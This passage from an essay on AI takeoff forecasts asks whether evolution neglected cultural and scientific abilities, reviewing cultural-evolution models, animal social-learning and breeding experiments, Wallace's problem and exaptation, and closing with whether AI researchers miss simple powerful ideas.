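Both accounts could be true at different scales. Suppose each group crosses a threshold when it grows large enough or meets enough neighbours, and groups do so at different times over tens of thousands of years, with some later falling back below it. The change might take only a few generations within a group, but the number of groups past the threshold would rise gradually across the species. Archaeologists with only a few dozen sites from each continent would see scattered early examples followed by a general increase,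 which is roughly what they have found.

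## Whether a little culture would have helped an ape

Regardless of how culture took off, the abilities behind it first had to evolve in apes that had very little culture. Christiano's explanation requires that evolution had long been able to produce these abilities, but that they did not spread because they barely helped the animals that had them. In the 2020 discussion of Ngo's post, Shah asked whether a monkey would have more offspring if a mutation gave it slightly more culture than the others.

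If a little culture would have helped an ape, natural selection should have favoured culture in many species, and we need another reason why only humans have so much of it. If not, it may have been useless to apes altogether, or useful only once many of them had it.

### Ngo's three explanations

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Ngo distinguishes cultural skills, such as imitation, teaching and language, from general cognitive skills, such as memory, and social skills, such as reading emotions. He thinks chimpanzees have fairly good cognitive and social skills but seriously lack cultural ones. He finds it striking that no other animal has even a simple language, though parrots can form words well.

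He considers three explanations for why other species lack advanced cultural skills. The skills may not be very useful until a species' other skills are close to human level, and he gives this a 40 per cent chance of being the main reason. He gives 45 per cent to the possibility that they would be useful but selection doesn't directly favour them, and 15 per cent to the possibility that they are too complex to evolve in an animal without near-human abilities of other kinds. He calls these figures very rough.

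Ngo calls Christiano's account the *changing selection pressures argument*. It makes the most sense if culture was useful but evolution did not select for it. In that case, a breeder selecting for culture could have improved it steadily from the start.

Ngo gives the 45 per cent mainly because he can imagine chimpanzees acquiring useful cultural skills after a few thousand years of strong artificial selection. He found complexity the hardest of the three to judge. Human infants learn language remarkably well, for example, but nobody knows how much of that ability rests on cognitive skills that took a long time to evolve. Overall, he was evenly divided on whether simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture. He defined a simple change as roughly one that moderate selection for culture could produce in 100,000 years, a small fraction of the time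 since humans and chimpanzees separated.

### Copying when there is little to copy

Boyd and Richerson (1996), in *Why Culture is Common, but Cultural Evolution is Rare*, ask when selection would favour the ability to learn by watching, despite its drawbacks. They distinguish this ability from a simpler kind of social learning. A young monkey that follows its mother around comes across the foods she eats and may learn to eat them without paying attention to what she does. Early hominins could have kept up simple stone flaking this way, because those who spent time near toolmakers would also have spent time near suitable stones. But if one of them found a better way to strike a flake, the improvement would have been lost when its inventor died, because the others each learned from scratch and could not start from the improved version, as an animal that learns by watching can.

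In their first model, an animal can acquire a skill that is worth *D* in offspring. It has a probability *d* of discovering the skill alone. In each generation there is a probability *u* that the environment changes and the old skill stops working. An animal with the copying ability watches *n* members of the previous generation, copies the skill if any of them has it, and otherwise tries to discover it alone. The ability itself costs *K*. If learning the skill takes the same effort either way, a rare copier does better than its neighbours when

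(1 − (1 − *d*)ⁿ)(1 − *u*)(1 − *d*)*D* > *K*

The left side is the value of the skill times the chance that at least one of the animals watched has it, the chance that it still works, and the chance that the copier would not have found it on its own. When everyone copies and each animal watches one other, the benefit is larger because the population has kept the discoveries of earlier generations. Boyd and Richerson show that the left side is then divided by *u* + (1 − *u*)*d*.

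The table gives the largest loss, as a share of the skill's value, that copying can cause and still be worthwhile if the environment changes once in a hundred generations and each copier watches one animal.

| Chance of discovering the skill alone | Highest cost while copiers are rare | Highest cost once everyone copies |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.9% | 65% |
| 10% | 8.9% | 82% |
| 50% | 25% | 49% |
| 90% | 8.9% | 9.9% |

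Suppose the ability to copy lowers an animal's fitness by 10 per cent of what the skill adds, and one animal in fifty discovers the skill alone. A lone copier is worse off, because the animal it watches probably lacks the skill. But if the whole population acquired the ability, the skill would become steadily more common, and the ability would be a net benefit after about six generations. Boyd and Richerson call this obstacle an "adaptive valley". It is deepest for difficult skills, which matter most for human culture.

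The valley is shallower if a copier can watch many others. With twenty animals to watch instead of one, a lone copier could gain up to 32 per cent of the skill's value even when only one animal in fifty discovers it. Many apes live in groups, so the valley might not have been much of a barrier for skills that a group member occasionally invents. A bigger group doesn't help with a skill that no individual could invent, because nobody in it has the skill yet.

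Boyd and Richerson's second model covers such skills. In it, each animal improves its behaviour a little during its life, and a copier can start from where someone else finished. If each animal closes 5 per cent of the gap between its starting point and the best technique, every generation in a population without copying gets 5 per cent of the way and no further. A population of perfect copiers gets 40 per cent of the way in ten generations and 92 per cent in fifty. The first copier, however, can gain only from the 5 per cent its neighbours have managed.

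These models imply fairly clearly, in answer to Shah's question, that a little more copying ability would often have brought no extra offspring. They also make Ngo's first two explanations hard to separate, because the same ability is useless to its first carriers and very useful once it is common. This is close to what Christiano's argument requires. A breeder who kept choosing the best copiers could take a population across the valley, and natural selection would then maintain the ability.

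Human ancestors had no breeder, so Boyd and Richerson suggest that the ability to learn by watching first evolved as a side effect. Their example is *theory of mind*, the understanding that others have their own beliefs and goals. It might have spread because it helped animals predict what their companions would do, and then also helped them copy those companions. Boyd and Richerson doubt that intelligence and social life are enough, since capuchin monkeys are clever and sociable, yet good laboratory studies had found no sign that they learn by watching.

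*The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, 2018) reports a similar barrier in a later simulation of 50 groups, which began with ten animals each. The animals could learn alone, from a parent or from other adults, and larger brains held more knowledge but were harder to maintain. The outcome depended heavily on *transmission fidelity*, the probability that a learner copies a skill correctly, which their model treats as the share of knowledge that survives copying. If social learning was already widespread at the start, large brains and heavy reliance on social learning evolved under many conditions once fidelity passed about 0.85. If the animals began by learning alone, which Muthukrishna and colleagues think more realistic, fidelity had to be nearly perfect. They warn that their assumptions may exaggerate this result.

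### When copying spreads but the species gains nothing

Social learning is common among animals, so some kinds of copying must have benefited animals from the beginning. Rogers (1988), in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, showed that such copying can spread without making a population any better off. His imaginary species, the snerdwump, lives in a changing environment and must choose between two behaviours. Some find out for themselves which behaviour is right, but the learning itself lowers their fitness. Others copy a member of the previous generation, which lowers their fitness little or not at all but may leave them with outdated information.

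Suppose that a snerdwump with no information has an average fitness of 1, that the right behaviour raises this to 2, and that learning the behaviour alone uses up half of the gain. Individual learners then have a fitness of 1.5. If the environment changes in one generation out of ten and copying doesn't reduce fitness, the first copier has a fitness of 1.9, because it gets nearly up-to-date information without the loss from learning alone. Copying therefore spreads. But as it becomes common, copiers increasingly copy other copiers, and their information gets older. The two kinds of snerdwump do equally well when about 89 per cent of them copy, and everyone's fitness is then back to 1.5.

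The first snerdwump to copy passes Shah's test easily, yet the species ends up where it started. So even if a slightly more cultural monkey had more offspring, its descendants would not necessarily go on to develop science. The copying that spreads most easily saves animals the effort of learning things they could learn alone, and it need not add to what the population knows.

Rogers concluded that if human culture does raise average fitness, it must have some feature that his model leaves out. One such feature is knowledge that builds up over generations. Another is that copiers can learn alone when copying fails. They do this in Boyd and Richerson's first model, so they keep adding discoveries and average fitness rises, whereas the copiers in Rogers's model never discover anything.

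### How accurately an animal has to copy

Ngo supports the idea that culture was not yet useful with an argument about how accurately skills are copied. Suppose a skill passes from one animal to another until one fails to learn it. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the average number of attempts up to and including the first failure is 1/(1 − *p*). That average is 10 when *p* is 0.90 and 20 when *p* is 0.95. A small improvement in copying can therefore double both how long a skill survives and how long there is for someone to improve it. As in the earlier model of skills handed down through generations, the last improvements in accuracy matter most.

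He took this from simulations by Lewis and Laland (2012), in *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*. They began with a group that had two of ten possible simple skills. At each step, the group invented another simple skill, combined two skills into a new one, modified an existing skill, or lost one. Less useful skills were more likely to disappear. They ran every combination of probabilities ten times, for 5,000 steps each time.

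The probability of losing a skill mattered most, explaining about 75 per cent of the variation in how rich and complex the culture became, compared with 30 per cent for combination and 10 per cent for modification. The rate of inventing simple skills had no significant effect. Culture could barely accumulate when the loss probability was 0.5, but it accumulated much more when the probability fell to 0.4.

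This threshold arises because exactly one event happens at each step of the simulation, so a group with a loss probability above 0.5 loses skills more often than it gains them. At 0.4, a group can gain up to 60 skills and lose 40 in every hundred steps, which would leave about 1,000 after a full run. Lewis and Laland also let the rates vary independently and again found that loss mattered most, so the result does not depend entirely on this rule. But they used the loss rate as a stand-in for fidelity, and they noted that nobody had measured how accurately different species copy. Their model also tracks the skills of a whole group and has no individuals, so it can't show whether a slightly better copier would have more offspring.

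The chain arithmetic has a different weakness, since it assumes that everyone has one teacher. Enquist, Strimling and colleagues (2010), in *One cultural parent makes no culture*, showed that a skill passed on this way nearly always dies out unless the copying is perfect. If animals copy with a fidelity of 0.9, only 35 per cent of those that would have the skill under perfect copying still have it after ten generations, and about 0.5 per cent after fifty. A useful skill might survive by keeping its owners alive longer, but at that fidelity it would have to lengthen their lives by more than 11 per cent.

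The result is completely different when each learner has several teachers. With *n* teachers chosen at random, a skill can persist in a large population if *pn* is greater than 1. Two teachers are enough if copying succeeds more than half the time, and with a fidelity of 0.9, about 99 per cent of the population will have the skill. A group with many potential teachers can therefore maintain simple skills even if copying is quite poor. This fits the long-lasting traditions of many animals, and it means that improving fidelity from 0.90 to 0.95 might matter very little for a simple skill.

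Another objection, from a reader of Ngo's post, is that some skills are easier to copy than others. Catching a fish, for example, is easier to learn than building a house. Even if each skill starts to persist quite suddenly once copying is good enough for it, different skills will reach that point at different times, so the total number of lasting skills may rise smoothly. For instance, if each learner has two teachers and there are ten skills of evenly increasing difficulty, the skills become sustainable one after another as copying improves, and no single improvement makes much difference.

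Ngo accepted this as a good point but answered that fidelity probably matters more when some skills are prerequisites for others. For example, suppose a technique works only if a learner copies all *k* steps correctly, and the chance of copying each step correctly is *p*. The chance of getting every step right is then *p*ᵏ. With two teachers, the technique lasts only if this chance is above one half.

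| Chance of copying each step | Average chain for one step, with one teacher | Longest technique that lasts, with two teachers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 5 attempts | 3 steps |
| 0.90 | 10 attempts | 6 steps |
| 0.95 | 20 attempts | 13 steps |
| 0.99 | 100 attempts | 68 steps |

The steep rise therefore returns for complicated techniques, though it largely disappears for simple ones. In the stone tools that Paige and Perreault studied, the most complicated techniques went from seven steps to 18. By this arithmetic, the chance of copying each step would have had to rise only from about 0.91 to 0.96. The calculation is too simple to estimate what happened, since toolmakers may have had more than two teachers and some steps are much harder than others.

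Learners can also correct their mistakes. Truskanov and Prat argue in *Cultural transmission in an ever-changing world* that copying by trial and error may be more robust than precise imitation, because conditions vary. A toolmaker who has forgotten one blow can keep trying until the flake comes off. This makes long techniques less fragile than the table implies, at least when the learner can tell whether the result works.

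The early benefits of better copying may also differ from the later ones. *The evolution of high-fidelity social learning* (2020) found that accurate social learning evolves when learning alone is burdensome and infrequent, and that it is more robust when skills are simple and problems easy. The early benefits may thus have come from simple skills, where extra accuracy adds little to what a group can keep. Experiments with people do show that accuracy matters for harder tasks. In studies that *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* reviews, chains of participants made things such as paper aeroplanes, hand-axes and baskets, and improvements were more likely to build up when participants could teach or talk.

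### Honesty, favours and family

Language brings problems that copying a toolmaker does not. An animal that watches another crack a nut can see the nut open, but a listener can't see whether a report of distant food is true. Ngo asks what would stop speakers from deceiving listeners, and why listeners would return the favour if the information was good. A speaker also needs someone who understands. Boyd and Richerson describe earlier models in which passing on a behaviour takes two genetic changes, one in the animal that gives the information and one in the animal that receives it, and neither does much without the other.

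These difficulties support the idea that culture would have been useful but selection didn't favour it. Ngo is not fully convinced, because many animals, including chimpanzees, do help one another. Such behaviour could have begun among relatives and then spread, and he notes that Laland proposes a similar origin for language in his book *Darwin's Unfinished Symphony*. Ngo finds it strange that evolution could overcome cheating in other kinds of help but not in culture, which was supposedly even more useful. The adaptive valley may explain the difference, because a gift of food is valuable the first time anyone gives one, while teaching is worth little until the teacher knows something that the pupil would not soon discover alone.

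Once parents know something worth teaching, selection can favour teaching without foresight. In the earlier example of a band of early humans, teachers lost 1 per cent of their offspring and became rarer because every family shared the benefit. Suppose instead that they teach only their own children, and this raises the children's survival by 2 per cent. Even after the 1 per cent loss, teachers leave almost 1 per cent more surviving offspring than their neighbours. Teaching would spread from 1 per cent of the band to half of it in about 470 generations, or some 12,000 years. Christiano's claim that individuals barely benefit from passing on knowledge may still be right for apes whose children would learn the same things anyway.

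Teaching within the family reduces the problem of trust, but as Enquist and colleagues point out, skills will slowly disappear if children learn only from their mothers. Much primate learning may be of this kind. Enquist and colleagues cite a review of reports of young primates learning from adults, in which infants learned from their mothers in 33 of 46 cases. Aunts and grandmothers could also teach, but relatives tend to know the same things, so they are less useful than the randomly chosen teachers in the model. Culture may have needed groups in which the young could safely learn from many adults, which would fit well with Henrich's account of why our ancestors came to live in larger groups with more relatives nearby.

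### What chimpanzees and bees can already learn

If cultural skills were too complex for other animals, we would expect those animals to learn from one another only what they could work out alone. This was a common view of apes. *Do as I do* (University of St Andrews, 2024) calls it the "zone of latent solutions" hypothesis, in which ape culture consists of things that several members of a group come up with independently.

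Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues tested the idea by giving two groups of chimpanzees, 66 animals in all, a box of food that took three steps to open, according to Scimex's *Chimps can learn to solve puzzles by watching each other*. In three months, no chimpanzee opened it. The researchers then trained one animal from each group and let the others watch. Over the next three months, 14 more learned to open the box. The way the skill spread through the animals' social networks supported the conclusion that the chimpanzees had learned it from others.

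Scimex's *Chimpanzees need teachers to learn tool-use* describes a field experiment in which Kathelijne Koops and colleagues gave wild chimpanzees nuts and stones. The chimpanzees did not start cracking the nuts, although a nearby community does so regularly. This suggests that nut cracking is hard to invent and that chimpanzees who do it probably learned from others, but the experiment doesn't show directly how they learned.

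Even bumblebees can learn a two-step task from one another. Bridges and colleagues (2024) trained bees to open a box by pushing one tab aside and then moving another to reach sugar water. The training was difficult, and the experimenters had to add a temporary reward for the first step. Some untrained bees learned both steps from the trained ones without that reward, while bees that had no trained demonstrator failed to open the box.

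These experiments weaken the claim that cultural skills are too complex for other animals, at least if a short sequence of actions counts. A bee's brain is tiny, so the first steps towards culture evidently don't require a near-human mind. The simplest kind of accumulation may not require one either, since *Cumulative route improvements spontaneously emerge in artificial navigators* reproduced the gradual improvement of pigeons' routes in a simulation that involved no sophisticated thought or communication. None of this shows how hard it would be to evolve language or deliberate teaching, the skills Ngo had most in mind.

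The experiments also suggest that animals in nature may lack a solution worth copying. In both puzzle-box studies, people supplied one that the animals had failed to find, and the animals that copied it got food immediately. Outside the laboratory, a chimpanzee with the same ability would usually be watching others do what it could have worked out alone. Bumblebees face an additional limit because most colonies die out at the end of the season, and their knowledge is lost.

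In Utrecht University's *Chimpanzees are able to learn from their conspecifics what they cannot innovate*, Van Leeuwen is cautious about the comparison with humans, pointing out that this is only one study and that people are much more inclined to learn from one another. People readily copy actions that seem to have no purpose, while chimpanzees mostly don't. Only about a fifth of the chimpanzees learned to open the box, even though they had months to do so. The toddlers that Herrmann and colleagues compared with apes were also much better than the apes at copying a demonstrated solution. A breeder might fairly easily strengthen the inclination to copy, because the animals already have some ability to learn this way, but nobody knows how far that would take them.

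### What breeding experiments can tell us

Ngo's thought experiment about breeding monkeys for progress towards a technological civilisation would take far too long to carry out, but Kotrschal and colleagues (2013) did a related experiment, breeding guppies for larger or smaller brains relative to their bodies. Brain size changed within a few generations, and large-brained females did better than small-brained ones at a learning task involving numbers. But the large-brained fish also had smaller guts and fewer offspring.

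The guppies show that a species can have plenty of inherited variation in an ability that natural selection isn't increasing. In ordinary conditions the larger brains might never have spread, because their net effect was to reduce the number of offspring. A breeder can select for them anyway, so the experiment supports Christiano's general claim that a different selection target can quickly produce a different animal. It is much weaker evidence about culture, since the researchers selected for brain size and tested fish that were learning alone.

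Research on foxes bears more closely on the social side of the question. Over several decades, breeders in Siberia selected foxes for how calmly they approached people. Hare and colleagues (2005) then hid food and used gestures such as pointing to show young foxes where it was. Foxes from the tame line used these gestures as well as dog puppies did, and better than foxes from a line not bred for tameness. Breeders had not selected either line for its ability to read gestures.

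These foxes' ability to read gestures was therefore a by-product. Perhaps animals that are less afraid of people, or more interested in them, can apply social skills they already had. This makes Boyd and Richerson's proposed side effect more believable, because a change in temperament could have made our ancestors better at learning from one another before copying itself gave them an advantage. It also suggests that some useful changes are simple. But following a pointing hand to food is much simpler than learning a technique and passing it on, and the foxes did not build up knowledge over generations.

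A more direct test would breed animals for copying and give them something worth copying. Researchers could train a few animals in each generation to open a box, let the young watch, and breed from those that learned best. If, after many generations, these animals learned no better than animals bred at random, the case for complexity would be stronger. If they improved steadily, Christiano's account would gain some support, but only for the ability to copy. To find out whether culture rises smoothly, the researchers would eventually have to stop training demonstrators and see how many steps the animals could keep and add to without help.

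The choice of animal would matter too. Ngo preferred monkeys for his thought experiment because chimpanzees may already have most of the other abilities that culture needs. Breeding chimpanzees for culture might produce a sudden improvement just because selection for culture had started so late. A fair comparison would begin with an animal that lacks both cultural abilities and the other abilities that culture needs.

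## How abilities shaped by foraging came to serve science

A talent for algebra didn't help anyone in the Stone Age raise more children, so selection can't have favoured scientific ability as such. It must be a by-product of abilities that selection favoured for other reasons, much as the Siberian foxes bred for tameness also became good at reading human gestures. But in humans the by-product is so large that Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, concluded that selection alone could not have produced the human mind.

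### Wallace's problem

Alfred Russel Wallace, who worked out natural selection independently of Darwin, argued in his 1870 essay *The Limits of Natural Selection as Applied to Man* that selection improves an animal only enough for it to survive among its rivals, so it can't build an organ far more powerful than its owner needs. The human brain seemed to him to be such an organ. Converted to millilitres, the average brain sizes he gave were about 1,540 for northern Europeans, 1,340 for Aboriginal Australians and Tasmanians, and 460 to 490 for orang-utans and gorillas. He wrote that some peoples with these large brains counted only to three or five, and that a brain slightly larger than a gorilla's would have been enough for the life they led. Yet they could evidently do far more with training.

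Wallace held strictly to the view that selection is short-sighted, writing that it "can look only" to what materially benefits an individual or a race at the time. He argued that if an organ was useless at first and became essential much later, something must have foreseen the later use, just as breeders had a purpose in mind when they produced the London dray-horse. He accepted that a sense of justice could spread because it made a tribe stronger against other tribes, but he couldn't see what early humans would have gained from ideas of infinity or abstract number. He concluded that "a superior intelligence" had guided human development.

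The palaeontologists Stephen Jay Gould and Elisabeth Vrba (1982) explain in *Exaptation* that Darwin recognised the flaw in Wallace's argument. Selection built the brain for some complicated set of tasks, but a structure that intricate can also do countless things that played no part in its evolution. Evolution needed no foresight to produce the abstract abilities if they arose along with the useful ones.

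Wallace also badly underestimated foragers. He shared the racial prejudices of his time and thought that foragers hunted with no more forethought than wolves or foxes. In response, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2010), in *The cognitive niche*, cites the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon's account of how the Yanomamö of the Amazon hunt armadillos. The hunters recognise an occupied burrow by the insects around its entrance, fill it with smoke, find the other entrances by watching where the smoke comes out, and seal them. On one hunt, after the hunters had dug several holes that missed the burrow, a man pushed a knotted vine down the tunnel and twirled it so that the others could hear where to dig. He then laid the vine on the ground to mark how far the tunnel ran. Stibbard-Hawkes (2025), in *Hominin cognition*, cautions that foragers' possessions are also an unreliable guide to their minds.

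If Darwin's reply to Wallace is right, and a brain can do much more than selection built it for, foraging and science may need quite different abilities. If the other reply is right, and foraging is much harder than Wallace thought, foraging and science may need many of the same abilities.

### Adaptation and exaptation

Gould and Vrba proposed the word *exaptation* for useful features that selection did not build for their present use, and kept *adaptation* for those it did. Darwin had described one example, the gaps between the bones of a young mammal's skull, which help it through the birth canal. Young birds and reptiles have the same gaps but only need to break out of an egg, so the gaps are an exaptation for birth.

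An exaptation can begin as an adaptation for something else or as a side effect with no use. In one common account of the origin of birds, feathers first kept the animals warm, larger feathers on the arms then helped them catch insects, and they flew only later. Gould and Vrba use this account to illustrate their terms, without insisting that it is correct. They think most of what the brain now does to help people survive is exaptation.

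The term *exaptation* doesn't quite fit scientific ability, because an exaptation must improve its owner's chances of surviving or reproducing, and it isn't obvious that doing science has this effect. *By-product ability* avoids the problem. Once feathered animals began to fly, selection reshaped their bones, muscles and feathers for flight, but it has not had time to adapt human brains to science. Modern science is fewer than twenty generations old, while a mutation with a 3 per cent advantage takes hundreds of generations to spread.

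The term removes the need for Wallace's guiding intelligence as an explanation, but it doesn't specify how much a by-product can do. An ability that evolved for foraging can be useful for some other tasks but not all, so researchers still need to explain which foraging abilities could be used for mathematics, and how.

### Outwitting plants and animals

Pinker's explanation starts from the fact that, apart from fruit, almost everything an animal eats is part of another organism that would be better off keeping it. Prey evolve speed and armour, plants evolve poisons, and the animals that eat them evolve ways round these defences over many generations. Humans can get round a defence within a lifetime by working out how it functions and making a trap or soaking out a poison. Prey and plants can respond only by evolving, which is far slower. The anthropologists John Tooby and Irven DeVore called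 this way of living the *cognitive niche*.

In Pinker's account, three abilities evolved together in this niche: reasoning about causes, cooperating with people outside the family, and language. Each made the others more valuable. Unlike someone who gives away a fish, someone who explains how to fish still has what they shared. Language so let people do one another large favours while giving up little, which rewarded cooperation and made knowledge more valuable to whoever had it. Pinker cites data from hunter-gatherers in which men did not produce as much food as they ate until they were 18, and were most productive at 32. This suggests that hunting depends heavily on knowledge that takes years to acquire.

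None of this requires anyone to think about infinity. Pinker explains how people came to do so through *metaphorical abstraction*, the ability to apply ways of thinking about concrete things to abstract ones. English speakers say that a messenger went from Paris to Istanbul, that an inheritance went to Fred and that a light went from green to red, as if ownership and colour were places. Children also invent such comparisons, which suggests that people aren't just repeating fixed phrases without noticing the metaphor. One child asked, "Can I have any reading behind the dinner?", using a word for space to talk about time.

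Pinker thinks these comparisons are useful because the same logic applies to both things being compared. Something that moves from one place to another is no longer at the first, just as something Michael gives to Lisa no longer belongs to him. An object's position thus works like the value of a variable, and a push works like a cause. People can combine such ideas without limit, as they combine words into sentences. Pinker suggests that a mind with these abilities could do modern science.

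He also points out that science does not come naturally to people. In most times and places they have counted exactly only to two and estimated anything larger. Their untrained ideas about motion resemble medieval physics, and their untrained ideas about living things do not allow for evolution. To learn chemistry, students have to stop thinking of a substance as having an essence and picture tiny objects joined together. We would expect these difficulties if science were a by-product, and they remove part of Wallace's puzzle, because the ability he wanted to explain is less natural than he thought.

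Pinker's account can support either side of the disagreement about generality. He sees reasoning, language and cooperation as ordinary adaptations, with exaptation playing no primary role in their origin, but his account of science relies on people using them for new purposes. He also says metaphorical abstraction evolved to multiply the inferences people could make about subjects other than those their ways of thinking were first adapted to. If so, selection favoured a kind of generality, though not for its use in science. The children's mistakes show that people readily extend spatial ideas, but the mistakes can't show how that habit affected our ancestors' reproduction.

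### Whether trackers were already doing science

Louis Liebenberg thinks foraging and science are closely related. He left a physics degree at the University of Cape Town to study tracking, which he learned from San hunters in the Kalahari. In *Tracking Science* (2013), he distinguishes two ways of following an animal. In *systematic* tracking, the hunter goes from one sign to the next, relying on what such signs have meant before. In *speculative* tracking, the hunter forms a hypothesis about what the animal was doing, predicts where it went, looks for signs there, and revises the hypothesis if there are none.

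One of Liebenberg's teachers, !Nam!kabe Molote, was following a wildebeest when he came to several sets of footprints. He judged that the same animal had made them on different days, and inferred that it usually fed there. As it was nearly midday, he expected the animal to be resting in the shade nearby. He followed the fresh tracks and found it under a tree. Liebenberg compares this with physics, where researchers use particles and forces they can't see to explain what they can. He concludes that tracking needs fundamentally the same intellectual abilities as modern physics.

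Liebenberg thinks a hypothesis in tracking, like one in science, can also reveal something new. Near Cape Town he found the prints of a caracal, a kind of wildcat, that had pounced to the left, twisted and leapt to the right. He first supposed it was chasing a mouse, but there were no mouse tracks, and the second leap had left deep prints although it covered little ground. The next day he realised that the cat might have jumped straight up to catch a bird in the air, which he had not known caracals could do. This explained the signs he already had well, but he doesn't describe any later observation that tested it.

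The philosopher Peter Carruthers, in *The roots of scientific reasoning*, takes up the proposal in a more limited form. San hunters often have to follow a wounded antelope for hours because their arrow poison takes 6 to 48 hours to work. The hunters suggest explanations for faint marks, argue about them, and drop the ones that fail. Carruthers thinks this reasoning is broadly the same as scientists' reasoning, but he denies that tracking is a science, because hunters want to find one animal and scientists want to understand nature in general.

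Carruthers also thinks people are largely born with the principles for judging explanations. Adults teach boys very little about tracking. The boys practise on insects, lizards and small rodents, and listen to stories of hunts that they could hardly follow without already having some sense of what makes a good explanation. This is plausible, but a boy who follows thousands of trails and regularly finds out whether he was right could learn a good deal from his mistakes. Carruthers also admits that he found no direct evidence that trackers prefer simpler explanations, as scientists do, though he strongly expects that they do.

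Most hunter-gatherers share meat equally, so if selection favoured this reasoning, it probably wasn't because skilled hunters fed their own children better. Carruthers notes that successful hunters still father more children. Competition for mates could therefore have pushed the ability beyond what finding food required, which would weaken Wallace's assumption that an animal's way of life sets a fixed limit on the mind it needs. *The evolution of language by sexual selection* (2022) starts from a modern form of Wallace's puzzle, that human intelligence seems to exceed anything life on the savannah demanded.

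The philosopher Robert Paul Wolff (2015) finds Liebenberg convincing on how trackers think, but calls the step from that thinking to modern science "very debatable". McCauley (2013), in *Scientific Method as Cultural Innovation*, resists definitions of science broad enough to find its roots in basic features of human or even animal thinking, and treats scientific method as something that cultures developed. Mathematics is a particular difficulty for Liebenberg, because a hunter can test many hypotheses without calculating anything. In *The CyberTracker Story* (2026), Liebenberg says that one needs to show that tracking uses the same reasoning as physics and mathematics.

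### How much foraging and science have in common

The earlier example with invented numbers shows why the overlap matters. In it, technological ability rose by 0.1 for every unit by which selection raised foraging skill. Suppose that scientific ability rises at the same rate and that selection never favours it directly. After foraging skill has risen by 30 units, scientific ability stands at only 3 and is still largely undeveloped. If the overlap were 0.9 instead, it would stand at 27, because selection would have been improving something close to a general ability even though nobody was doing science.

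We can't tell from the achievements of science which case is closer to the truth, because nobody knows how well a brain of the same size would do science if selection had shaped it for that purpose. People could be very poor scientists by that standard and still have reached the Moon by building on one another's work.

The rapid spread of science is the best evidence for a large overlap between the abilities used in foraging and those used in science. People all over the world have learned science within a few centuries, including many whose recent ancestors had no writing. Carruthers considers it very implausible that populations everywhere underwent the same important genetic change even in the 10,000 years since farming began. The necessary brain was therefore in place before then. But the spread of science is evidence about what people can learn, and far fewer people can invent calculus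 than can learn it from a teacher. The overlap may consist partly of a talent for learning. *The origins of human cumulative culture* (2022) argues that the most advanced human mental abilities came from selection for passing on culture efficiently among foragers. The ability that lets a child learn what a foraging band knows may also let a child learn physics.

Science also arrived very late. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, and organised experimental science took shape in Europe within the last five hundred years, drawing on mathematics and astronomy from older civilisations elsewhere. If hunters already had nearly all the abilities that science needs, it is odd that they went without it for more than 99 per cent of the species' history. Carruthers answers that they lacked leisure, writing, printing, instruments, free debate, the aim of understanding nature in general, and the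 belief that theories need experimental tests, none of which requires new genes.

However, the length of that list shows how little an unaided brain can do. Scientists need written records because they can't hold enough data in memory, and they need critics because they miss their own mistakes. Even Galileo and Newton worked out their theories while corresponding with others. Pinker adds that universities have to keep people from accepting a department head's theory out of deference to rank, which comes naturally in small societies. *Cognitive novelties, informational form, and structural-causal explanations* (2020) describes an approach that goes further and attributes reading, writing and mathematics largely to learning environments that people have built. On this approach, an ape-like mind would have needed only small changes in attention, working memory, self-control and social tolerance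 to begin relying more on what others knew.

The abilities foragers needed probably overlap a lot with some parts of science and little with others. A geologist who infers an ancient flood from a layer of gravel is reasoning in a way a tracker would recognise. Lenssen-Erz discusses present-day hunters who interpret prehistoric human footprints, so tracking can now serve archaeology. Exact calculation, formal proof and statistics have much less in common with anything foragers needed. Carruthers claims that people are born with nearly everything science needs, but accepts that this would be a considerable exaggeration if mathematical training makes a mind fundamentally different. It would help to know whether skilled trackers who never went to school are better than their neighbours at unfamiliar causal puzzles unrelated to animals.

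### What short-sighted selection explains

Natural selection's lack of foresight explains why people have no inborn gift for statistics comparable to a child's gift for language. It may also have delayed science, since brains better suited to mathematics might have produced it sooner. But it can't be the whole reason for the delay, which ended without any known genetic change. In the centuries before modern science, people gained mostly knowledge, tools and institutions.

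Short-sightedness also doesn't explain why humans gained so much scientific ability as a by-product. Selection didn't favor scientific ability in chimpanzees either, and they cannot do science at all. It could also have produced expert hunters whose reasoning worked only on animals. Perhaps human foragers met such varied prey, plants and rivals that they needed a flexible way of reasoning. Or, as Yudkowsky's argument from handaxes implies, a mind good enough for one kind of problem may tend to be good for many others. Christiano can accept either possibility, but his explanation then needs more than short-sightedness. At some point after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, selection must have begun to favor abilities that happened to have far more in common with science than the ones it had favored before.

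## Whether AI developers select for what evolution neglected

Even if evolution neglected the abilities behind culture and science, AI developers may be neglecting others. Christiano's 2018 forecast of smooth progress requires the field as a whole, though not necessarily each training run, to reward the right abilities all along. Several years of measurements are now available to compare with his forecast.

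### Simple ideas that researchers miss

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Ngo gave only a 30 per cent chance that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AI systems. Researchers can miss such a change because nobody thinks of it or because mainstream academics dismiss it. His example is neural networks, programs loosely modelled on brain cells. The field dismissed their potential after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published their book *Perceptrons* in 1969, yet today's leading language models all use them.

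To judge how easily AI researchers could do better than evolution, Ngo suggests imagining that we had never seen any animal learn through culture. He suspects we would not have predicted that cultural learning would hugely increase chimpanzees' reproductive success. AI researchers can take humans as a model, but Ngo points out that they have made little progress in understanding how human intelligence works.

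A late idea may also have a larger effect, depending on how ideas combine with computing power. If computing power can substitute for ideas, its steady growth will make up for gaps between new ideas. But if each makes the other more effective, the gaps matter more. Suppose a system's ability is its computing power raised to the power 0.3, and a new idea increases this exponent to 0.4. With 1,000 units of computing power, ability rises from about 8 to 16, which would otherwise take ten times as much computing power. With a million units, it rises from about 63 to 251, which would otherwise take a hundred times as much. If computing power grows fourfold each year, the idea is equivalent to less than two years of that growth in the first case and more than three in the second. Ngo's best guess, which he calls very uncertain, is that ideas and computing power in AI have come to reinforce each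 other more as researchers have stopped building specialised knowledge into their programs by hand.

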